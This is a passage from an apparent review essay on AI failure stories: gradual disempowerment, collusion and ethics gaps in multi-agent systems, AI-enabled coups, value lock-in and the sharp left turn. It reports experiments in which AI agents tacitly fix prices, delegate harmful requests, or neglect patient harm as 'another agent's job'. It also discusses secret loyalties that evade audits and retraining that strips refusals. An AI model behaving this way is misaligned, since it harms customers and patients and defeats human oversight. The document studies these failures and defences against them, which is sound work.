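Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

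Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, though they could not tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is worrying for training that relies on human feedback. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers that a standard reward model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Ordinary training therefore seems to offer little protection against disempowerment.

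The study provides much less evidence about society. It covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation in isolation, so it cannot follow a person over time. It also measures something different from the loss of influence in the story. A worker who loses a job to AI may never have talked to a chatbot, and may see the situation accurately. Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates, yet it is paid work in which AI could replace people.

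Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want. This is plausible, but the data do not test it.

### Whether loyal AI would protect its users

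The most direct objection to the story is that people with aligned AI assistants could use them to defend their interests. The assistants would notice the danger, explain it, and help their users organise, invest and vote. People could also hold shares in the companies that profit from AI, so their wealth would grow with the economy.

A related objection is that delegating work to a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown, would not disempower people. Some researchers think of such an AI as an extension of its user, more like an artificial limb than a servant. On this view, if corrigibility worked, the people who used AI would become more powerful as AI improved.

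The objection is right about the user, but the user is often an organisation. A corrigible AI that belongs to an employer extends the employer's power, including its power to operate without staff. Something similar can happen between individuals, as the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) suggests. Owning shares protects people only while governments and courts enforce property rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

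Loyal assistants might not solve every problem, even if everybody had one. Suppose each state in an arms race has a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might prolong it by inventing more elaborate threats and commitments. A defender of the story has compared humanity's position to that of monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a city and have honest human lawyers. The lawyers do their best, but the monkeys gradually become a small group with little power. High bids and taxes eventually force them to sell the land, and rent then ruins them.

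Much of the disagreement is about whether cooperation problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone's advisers get smarter together. Nobody has good evidence about this. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they recommend AI delegates. Loyal assistants would probably help, especially if people had them before losing much of their bargaining power, but loyalty alone would not guarantee that people could reach an agreement.

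### Whether people would notice and resist

A gradual catastrophe should leave more time to react than a sudden one. If an AI-run company harmed people, lawsuits, newspaper stories and new laws would probably follow. Governments could ban particular uses of AI without banning the technology. Public concern would presumably grow as the effects became more obvious.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not recognise the problem while incomes are rising and services are improving. Those who do will have to act through institutions that AI companies are also trying to influence. The ratings in the Claude study modestly support this reply, since people often liked the conversations that put their independence at risk.

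Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual decline leave out the social mechanisms that could interrupt it. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and treat people as onlookers. Workers have organised against new technologies before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

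Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

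This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, though it is somewhat unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues consider only reinforcing feedback. They discuss checks and balances, explain why these might fail, and believe that people can still intervene. The historical examples are also limited because they rely on sources of power that AI would remove. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts work partly because soldiers may refuse to fire. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while the economy and the army still depend on people.

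Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. The critique makes the story seem less likely, perhaps considerably, but it does not supply a defence. Protest and regulation might prevent gradual disempowerment, but neither is an alignment technique.

### Handing over decisions on purpose

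In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should ever willingly give up control (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). According to a report described in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

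Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that Anthropic's chief executive wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro points out that Amodei is thereby separating whether AI should govern people from whether it should do more of their work and make more of the decisions involved.

Gradual disempowerment happens mainly through the automation of work. A company can reject government by AI and still automate its own work. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code in September. If most employers did the same, people could keep the right to vote but lose the economic importance that makes governments listen to them.

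## Harm from groups of individually aligned systems

A company that automates its work will often use many AI agents, which will interact with one another and with other companies' agents. Each agent could do what its developer intended while the group causes harm that nobody chose.

### How good behaviour fails to add up

Individually aligned agents can cause harm as a group when responsibility is divided among them. For example, a manager may split a job among several agents that each do their part well, but give none of them the task of checking whether the finished product is safe. Competition can also lead to harm, because customers may choose less careful agents if safety measures make careful ones slower, more expensive or less capable. This can happen even if every developer would have preferred to sell a careful agent.

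Agents can also copy one another's mistakes, in what is called an information cascade. Suppose a hundred agents take turns judging whether a news report is true. Each has some evidence of its own, which points the right way two times out of three, and each can see the earlier answers. The chance that the evidence misleads both of the first two agents is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. If that happens, a third agent with sound evidence sees two answers against it, and the sensible choice is to go along with them. Every later agent is in the same position, so all hundred can end up endorsing a false report, even if only the first two had misleading evidence. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, warn that agents that would never spread misinformation on their own could do so together in this way. Agents built from the same model may be even more vulnerable, because they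 are likely to make the same mistakes.

Finally, sellers can keep prices high without ever agreeing to do so, which economists call tacit collusion.

### Two shops that overcharge

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, simulated a market in which two AI agents set prices for rival shops. Each unit costs a shop 1 to supply, and each agent has instructions to maximise its own shop's profit in the long run. The agents can't talk to each other, but they can see each other's past prices. If one shop charges p and its rival charges r, the number of units the first shop sells in a round is

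100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

A shop that cuts its price therefore gains customers, some of them from its rival. The formula gives these results when both shops charge the same price:

| Price at both shops | Units each shop sells | Profit for each shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47, the competitive price | 47 | 22 |
| 1.73, the average that the agents reached | 43 | 31 |
| 1.93, the price a single owner of both shops would choose | 36 | 34 |

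Suppose both shops charge 1.73 and one cuts its price to 1.58. The profit of the shop that cut its price rises from 31 to 33 for that round, while its rival's falls to 23. If the rival cuts its price too, and both end up at 1.47, each earns only 22 a round from then on. An agent that expects this response earns more over time by keeping its price at 1.73. Customers keep paying about 17 percent more than they would in a competitive market, even though both agents have followed their instructions.

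Small changes in those instructions had a large effect on prices. The agents that charged 1.73 had been told not to undermine profitability. Agents told instead that lower prices usually sell more charged 1.40 on average, slightly below the competitive price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had already found that similar changes in wording affected the prices GPT-4 set, although both versions led to overcharging in their experiment. Their main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a note about avoiding price wars, it charged more, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation helps keep prices up.

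*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices do not prove collusion. In a cartel, the other sellers would respond to a price cut in a way that made it unprofitable, and whether they would do so cannot be determined from prices alone. The choice of remedy depends on whether there is collusion, but customers pay the same high prices in both cases.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

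Overcharging is a fairly mild harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 higher-stakes tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that US regulators had acted against, such as a bank's attempts to make more profit from its loans. The other two were software projects, one for a news recommender and one for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

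Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale of how well the consulting proposals followed Claude's published constitution. Single agents also refused more jobs, which raised their scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals and found the same pattern.

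Specialisation was part of the problem. A single agent had to think about the whole job, while an agent that only made financial projections could ignore the ethics of the plan. Some agents emailed their concerns to colleagues, who ignored the concerns and then left those agents off their emails.

The effect varied by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained just as large for the news recommender. The two GPT models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone.

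In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one agent can pass a harmful request to another. They gave six models 49 such requests, including one for a program that finds bank card and identity numbers in a database. Each model first worked alone. In a second test, one copy of the model received the request and could delegate it to another copy, which saw only the first copy's instructions.

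| Model | Requests fully carried out alone (of 49) | With delegation (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 |

DeepSeek's rate rose from 31 percent alone to 78 percent with delegation. Claude's fell from 20 to 4 percent, largely because the delegating copy usually refused. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the delegating agents also worked under extra pressure, such as a deadline. Without that pressure, DeepSeek carried out 23 requests, still more than it did alone.

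Ying and colleagues tried several defences on two models, and none worked for both. Warning the delegating agent that it would be held responsible for all its subordinate's actions cut DeepSeek's total from 38 to 11 but raised GPT-5's from 18 to 26. The requests were harmful from the start, so the experiment is partly about misuse, but it also suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request may not refuse when the work is divided between agents.

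Safety instructions can also increase dysfunction in a group of agents. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated ten residents of an institution whose authority figure becomes increasingly coercive, and varied how many of them had instructions to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. An index of group dysfunction rose when agents used sexual language or retreated into private thoughts, and fell when they used protective language. Giving the instructions to all ten agents rather than none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese, a reversal Fukui calls "alignment backfire". About 89 percent of the protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, which did little to stop the person causing harm.

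This is weaker evidence than the size of the effects suggests. The comparison was exploratory and used 150 of Fukui's 1,584 simulations, and the index relies on keyword counts. The English result held across three model families, but the Japanese reversal did not. Fukui also changed only the agents' prompts, so the result provides little evidence about alignment through training.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

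In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the gap that Shen and colleagues had found, and for ways to close it. They tested five Claude models on similar software and consulting tasks. In the software projects, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which had no direct contact with one another.

For the sepsis program, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

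(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. Srinivasan and colleagues used a single agent's choice as the standard for judging teams.

Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had the largest gap on this task. Its teams' detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested a team on one task could easily misjudge how it would behave on another.

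Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group neglect a problem that each would have dealt with alone. In the sepsis teams, often no agent ran the complete program on real patient records, so none discovered that it was sending sick people home. When agents did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it than an agent working alone. Some said it was another agent's job, some argued that nothing needed fixing, and some carried on with their assigned task without mentioning it. Developers often want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, because an agent that interferes outside its role can also cause harm, but here it left no agent looking after the whole system.

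To see how much of the gap this explained, the researchers adjusted for whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, this cut the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task by 84 percent, from 24 points to 4. That doesn't prove the three behaviours caused the difference, because they were not assigned at random. On the news recommender, the same adjustment removed only 16 percent of the advantage, and even that could have been chance. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to explain most of the gap on the sepsis task but little of it on the news recommender.

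Several obvious remedies did not consistently help: telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system, having agents report concerns to the manager, and having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

The best results came when the manager both wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe and appointed one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any agent's code. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the recommender score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

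| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

With both measures, the sepsis teams were safer on average than single agents. On the recommender, the measures closed about two-thirds of the gap with single agents, but teams running on Opus 4.6 were still 8 points behind. The measures seem to complement each other. In the sepsis task, the lead made teams more likely to test the program and fix its problems, while the document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own work. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised a team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it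 further.

Srinivasan and colleagues address one version of the failure story, in which a single developer runs the whole team and agents that behave well alone stop doing so together. They present the safety lead and the document as a way to prevent this. Their claim does not cover agents with conflicting goals, and they tested only teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. Because their standard is the behaviour of a single agent, a team that meets it can still have all of that agent's faults. A safety lead with hidden goals of its own would also be in an unusually good position to cause harm.

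### Agents from rival firms

A team can have a safety lead because one developer has authority over all its members, but rival shops have no common manager, so the defence against harm they cause together usually has to come from outside them.

Garra tried three remedies on the pricing agents that had charged 1.73, with seven runs of each. Telling the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average price to 1.58. Penalizing persistent overcharging reduced it to 1.51, close to the competitive price, even though the agents did not know how the penalty worked. Adding a third seller with random prices around the old competitive level reduced it to 1.33, but part of that drop came from simply having another seller in the market.

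In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) developed outside enforcement into what they call an alignment strategy. A public rulebook lists the allowed conduct and the penalties for breaches. One program checks the market's results for evidence of collusion, and another applies the penalties and keeps a permanent log. In simulated markets with two firms, severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of 90 runs without the rulebook and 5.6 percent of 90 runs with it enforced. A written ban without enforcement did not reliably reduce collusion.

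Other evidence on written bans is more encouraging. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices almost down to cost, well below the competitive level. Collusion also weakened when the two agents differed, which is a reason to expect less collusion in real markets than in experiments with identical agents. But even if a written ban works, a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include one in its agent's instructions.

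*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a pricing game to examine whether fine-tuning agents on such preferences reduces collusion. Fine-tuning is closer to an ordinary alignment technique than a rulebook is, but each firm would again have to choose to use it.

Cooperative AI research, which studies how agents can work together for mutual benefit, may offer a defence against some of these harms. Srinivasan and colleagues cite work by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) on formal contracts, which can help learning agents out of situations where each one's best choice leaves them all worse off. Research of this kind also bears on threats and destructive bargaining between AI systems. But the two shops that overcharge are already cooperating at their customers' expense, and agents that were better at cooperating might make this worse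 unless their training also gave weight to people outside the deal. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation lists collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of agents fail, along with miscoordination and conflict.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues make a partial claim at this scale, limited to collusion in markets where an authority can observe the results and impose penalties. Their method is debatable as an alignment technique because it changes the consequences of the agents' actions without changing their goals. This makes it closer to control or ordinary regulation.

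### A whole economy of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider what might happen if very large numbers of agents could hire one another. They argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents with complementary skills. Nobody would have designed or tested the system as a whole, and people might not immediately notice that it existed.

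*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes that agents trade in a "sandbox economy", a governed market partly separated from the rest of the economy. It recommends setting up safeguards in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often won't be able to supervise them in real time.

Many of the proposed safeguards address specific ways that well-behaved agents can cause harm together. To deal with divided responsibility, every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner and would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm. Safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, which should reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners. Software would check for trading patterns that suggest collusion. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading before a cascade could spread. Each agent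 would also have to be aligned before it could enter the market.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, but harm can escape through any connection to it. To resolve this conflict between safety and usefulness, they recommend building and testing prototypes, starting with narrow uses. The people checking important decisions might have too many to check, or a capable system might manipulate them. Pricing safety correctly is also hard when nobody can estimate the risks of a complex task beforehand. Firms might prefer to let their agents trade somewhere with fewer rules, which is presumably one reason the proposal includes international coordination.

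The proposal makes a partial claim to reduce harm from groups of agents at the scale of an economy. It covers some of the structural risks that Google DeepMind, where all five authors work, left out of its safety plan. But it is a framework for future work, and much of it depends on regulators.

Each of the three scales therefore has at least a partial defence against harm from groups of individually aligned systems. As the number of independent owners grows, the defences become less well tested and less like alignment techniques.

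### From the laboratory to catastrophe

None of these experiments shows that a group of aligned agents could cause a catastrophe. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately chose goals that no program could meet at the same time. This is a good way to expose differences between teams and single agents, but it cannot show how often such conflicts arise in practice or how much damage they do. A hospital would normally test a sepsis program before relying on it. Overcharging is costly, but a regulator can stop it, and human cartels have long done the same without threatening civilisation.

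For a failure like these to become catastrophic, the agents would need control over something that can do irreversible damage, such as weapons or essential infrastructure. The harm would also have to spread too fast for people to respond, or stay hidden until it was too late, and safeguards outside the group would have to fail. Andrew Critch's "Production Web" story describes one way this could happen, in which automated companies use up the resources that people need to live. That outcome requires competition to continue even after the damage is obvious, which no experiment with a team of nine agents can test.

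It is also hard to extrapolate from the experiments because the gap between teams and single agents does not consistently grow or shrink as models improve. Large groups might be more dangerous than small teams because their members act quickly and, if they run on the same model, share its blind spots. But Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group could be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can watch and regulate transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model.

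Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to make such judgements less speculative. Researchers would write down the exact rules by which agents interact, use simulations to find which rules are sufficient to produce a harm, test ways to prevent it, and then compare the results with data from real deployments. For a catastrophe, that last step would come too late, so the best available substitute would be reports of smaller failures in deployed groups of agents.

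## Power seized or locked in with obedient AI

In this story, a head of state, a company executive or a small group uses obedient AI systems to take power and make their rule permanent. The disaster is intentional, unlike gradual disempowerment or harm from groups of aligned systems.

### A coup without accomplices

People who seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn the public. AI could remove that need. Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders, and that a surveillance system could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information.

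The seizure need not be violent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, suggest that people who control a sufficiently powerful AI might take over covertly, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. A takeover might also require fewer people than before. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that once rival and open models match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a small group could disrupt vital digital infrastructure at the right moment, which might make overwhelming force unnecessary. Disrupting a government is much easier than running a country, though, so this makes the initial seizure of power more plausible than lasting control.

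A seizure of power becomes irreversible when the rulers no longer depend on anyone who might refuse orders. Dictatorships often end because the army changes sides, the ruling circle splits or the dictator dies. An obedient automated army would not change sides, and AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death.

### Why obedience can make it worse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that there is a trade-off between two dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people in virtually every intellectual ability. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity in pursuit of its own goals, while the people an aligned AGI obeys might use it to disempower everyone else. A misaligned system is a poor tool for a would-be dictator because a plan with many steps fails if the system starts pursuing something else halfway through. Techniques that make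 AI predictable and responsive remove this obstacle.

The trade-off doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment alone, since much depends on whom the system serves and whether its goals change with its operators' goals. If it serves only one group, nothing limits how badly it may treat everyone else, a problem that doesn't arise if it serves everyone whose interests matter morally. Under what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment, the system shares its operators' present goals and keeps those goals even if the operators later turn to tyranny. Under dynamic alignment, its goals change with theirs, which gives better protection against an AI takeover but also makes the system more useful to a dictator.

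To see how the trade-off works in practice, they look at particular techniques and ask who could misuse them.

| Technique | How it could help someone seize power | Who could use it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | It can make a model less honest as well as more honest | Developers, and anyone else who has the weights |
| Human feedback | It makes a model more useful to the people instructing it, and a little further training can override earlier limits | Developers, and any customers who can fine-tune the model |
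| AI feedback | It does the same with less human labour | The same people |
| Corrigibility | A system that accepts correction also accepts new goals | Whoever has the power to correct it |

The inventors of AI feedback acknowledged that the technique makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Human and AI feedback can also reduce misuse by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, but point out that users keep finding ways around such refusals. Developers can get around them more easily, by training the model to stop refusing.

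They call the matter "necessarily speculative", look at only a few techniques, and do not estimate how much each one raises the risk. They also do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment, since its protection against takeover may outweigh the added danger of misuse. Their argument seems most convincing for seizures of power by developers or governments, who have the fullest access to the model.

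A coup and misalignment can also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone using AI to attempt a coup would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take the power for itself. If so, would-be dictators have a selfish reason to want better alignment, and even coups that rely on badly aligned systems are a reason for everyone else to worry.

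### Approaches that might avoid the trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe several exceptions. One is research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. This makes the system harder to redirect, and it doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the system's goals. However, if developers choose the goals badly at the start, robustness could make the mistake harder to fix.

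Control is another candidate because it limits what a system can do instead of making it more responsive. Control methods could also use information about who is using which systems, and for what. Aligning AI with everyone's interests would in theory prevent any faction from using it against the rest, but a developer could retrain the system to serve a narrower group.

The last exception is an agent that resists misuse. A very capable agent with a stable goal of not letting people misuse it would probably succeed, but it is hard to get developers to build one. Customers may not want an assistant that refuses their requests, and many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible. Training might also produce the worst combination, an agent that is good at following instructions but doesn't refuse reliably.

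One possible compromise between corrigibility and resistance to misuse is a system that refuses to help with a coup but still lets people shut it down, like a soldier who refuses an order and accepts arrest. However, the plotters could still retrain the system and try again.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend a research programme, which they call worst-case AI safety, to look for ways to prevent takeover without giving anyone precise control over what AI does. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's own designers, and papers on alignment techniques to include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the techniques.

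### Refusals, audits and permissions

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude contains the most direct defence. As quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, it instructs Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This is meant to restore the kind of refusal that is lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials. It is a targeted claim because Anthropic names a necessary step in the story and trains its model not to take it.

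The model first has to recognise that a power grab is illegitimate. This may be hard when a president postpones an election during a real emergency and has a legal opinion supporting the delay. Plotters could also divide the work into parts that look harmless. In delegation experiments by Ying and colleagues, some models carried out far more harmful requests when they could pass the work to another agent.

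Anthropic can also change the rule. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the company doesn't specify who is in charge of amendments or who has to approve them, though the paper accepts that making the document hard to amend would be premature. An article in Lawfare raises the question of where a company gets the authority to issue a constitution at all. Amendments are the more urgent issue for this failure story, because a rule that applies to Anthropic protects people from the company only if its leaders cannot quietly remove it.

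A would-be ruler might prefer to leave the public rule in place and plant a secret loyalty, which makes a model covertly advance one person's or organisation's interests while it appears to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits without access to a model's internals mostly missed such loyalties, while checks of the training data did better. Audits like these are only a partial defence, because they look for hidden loyalties and a government could openly order a model to serve its leader. The insiders best placed to plant a loyalty may also control what data the auditors see.

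Developers can also limit who may give a model instructions. A company could require several people to approve any sensitive use, and Anthropic plans to have AI check its development logs for suspicious behaviour by staff. Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. These controls and laws are not alignment techniques. They could stop a rogue employee or a lone general, but would do little against a conspiracy among the people who hold the permissions.

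Arb Research's list also includes work on AI agents that obey the law. Such agents might refuse to help with an illegal coup, but this is a side benefit unless the researchers present the work as a defence against coups. This protection would also end if the new rulers changed the law.

| Defence | Grade of claim | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse illegitimate power grabs | Targeted | The developer, a government that can compel the developer, or a thief who has the weights |
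| Audits for hidden loyalties | Partial | A developer that withholds data, or a government that chooses the auditors |
| Limits on who may instruct a model | Partial, as a form of control | Whoever grants the permissions |
| Agents that obey the law | Incidental | Whoever makes or interprets the law |

This story is therefore not a complete gap by the definition used here. But the people who could remove each defence are also among those most able to seize power. The defences may still delay them, because retraining a model or replacing an auditor involves employees who might object, and outsiders might notice the change. This protection will weaken as AI does more of the work inside AI companies.

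### Whether existing institutions are enough

One could argue that preventing this outcome requires no new alignment technique. AI companies already have policies against misuse, laws already forbid coups, and democracies divide power among courts, legislatures and elected leaders. Several companies build advanced AI, so none has a monopoly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung lend some support to this view by arguing that misuse depends more on its social setting than a sudden AI takeover does. Measures such as independent risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between developers could reduce the risks of both misuse and takeover, without the trade-off that affects alignment techniques.

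Amodei thinks modern democracies have largely balanced state power against liberty, but considers their legal protections "not fully equipped" for powerful AI. The lawmakers who wrote American civil liberties law didn't imagine that a machine could infer so much from easily obtained data. Courts also depend on other people to carry out their rulings. If the police and the army were automated, a judge could declare a seizure of power illegal and have nobody to enforce the decision.

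A more basic problem is that somebody has to apply each of these safeguards. A developer enforces its own misuse policy, and a state enforces its own laws. These policies and laws may work well against a terrorist or a rogue customer but fail when the developer or state that enforces them seizes power. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, does not cover a seizure of power by the developer.

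Institutions probably offer the most protection when companies and governments are independent enough to expose each other. Publishing model weights might spread power further, but it would also let more people misuse the models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the overall effect is uncertain.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Values can also become locked in without a ruler. If a whole society settles on a mistaken belief, there may be no opponents left, whereas a dictatorship still has opponents who cannot change the regime. Nobody would then try to correct the mistake, even if elections were free and every AI system served its users faithfully. Dividing power would not help, because every institution would share the same view.

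*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. In the model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes imperfect measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle continues.

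If N counts the people and the AI together, the group locks in a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, and the group grows more and more certain of a wrong answer.

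The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the answer will be, and the answer could be quite close to the truth. In the model, people also never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking could pull a society away from lock-in, as could AI abilities that don't come from human data.

They also used a language model to simulate 100 people, who consulted an AI "authority" that knew only what the group believed. In a run about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people began in two camps but held almost identical views after 200 rounds. In real conversations with chatbots, the range of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. This is consistent with the feedback loop, but a loss of variety doesn't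 show permanent agreement on something false.

At least one technique is meant to keep moral correction possible. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed "progress alignment" in *ProgressGym*, in which an AI learns how moral beliefs change over time instead of copying today's. They argue that ordinary feedback training reinforces contemporary moral blind spots because the human raters share them. For example, training a model on the prevailing values of a slave-owning society might have made abolition harder.

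To test the idea, they trained 18 language models on historical texts, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time. Some methods realigned an AI with each new century's values, while others tried to anticipate future values by continuing past trends. If support for a practice fell from 80 percent to 60 percent over a century, a simple version might aim for 40 percent in the next.

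The test closest to the lock-in story let the AI and the simulated people influence each other. The best method that continued past trends scored 38.96, hardly better than the 38.65 for simple realignment. Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory" and admit that the historical models had limited success in reflecting how values changed.

"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" presents progress alignment as a technical solution to the lock-in of mistaken values. But its scoring gives more credit for resembling the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. If a dictator's propaganda had changed what people believed, an AI trained this way could treat the change as progress and promote it.

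## Systems far beyond human ability and goals that change after training

Training a model to be honest, accept shutdown or refuse to help with a coup protects people only as long as the trained behaviour lasts. Most alignment techniques assume that it will last as systems become more capable. In this failure story it doesn't, either because a system becomes too capable for the techniques to work or because its goals change after training.

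### The sharp left turn

The best-known version comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that an AI would begin to generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. At the same moment, its alignment would prove shallow. Soares calls this the sharp left turn.

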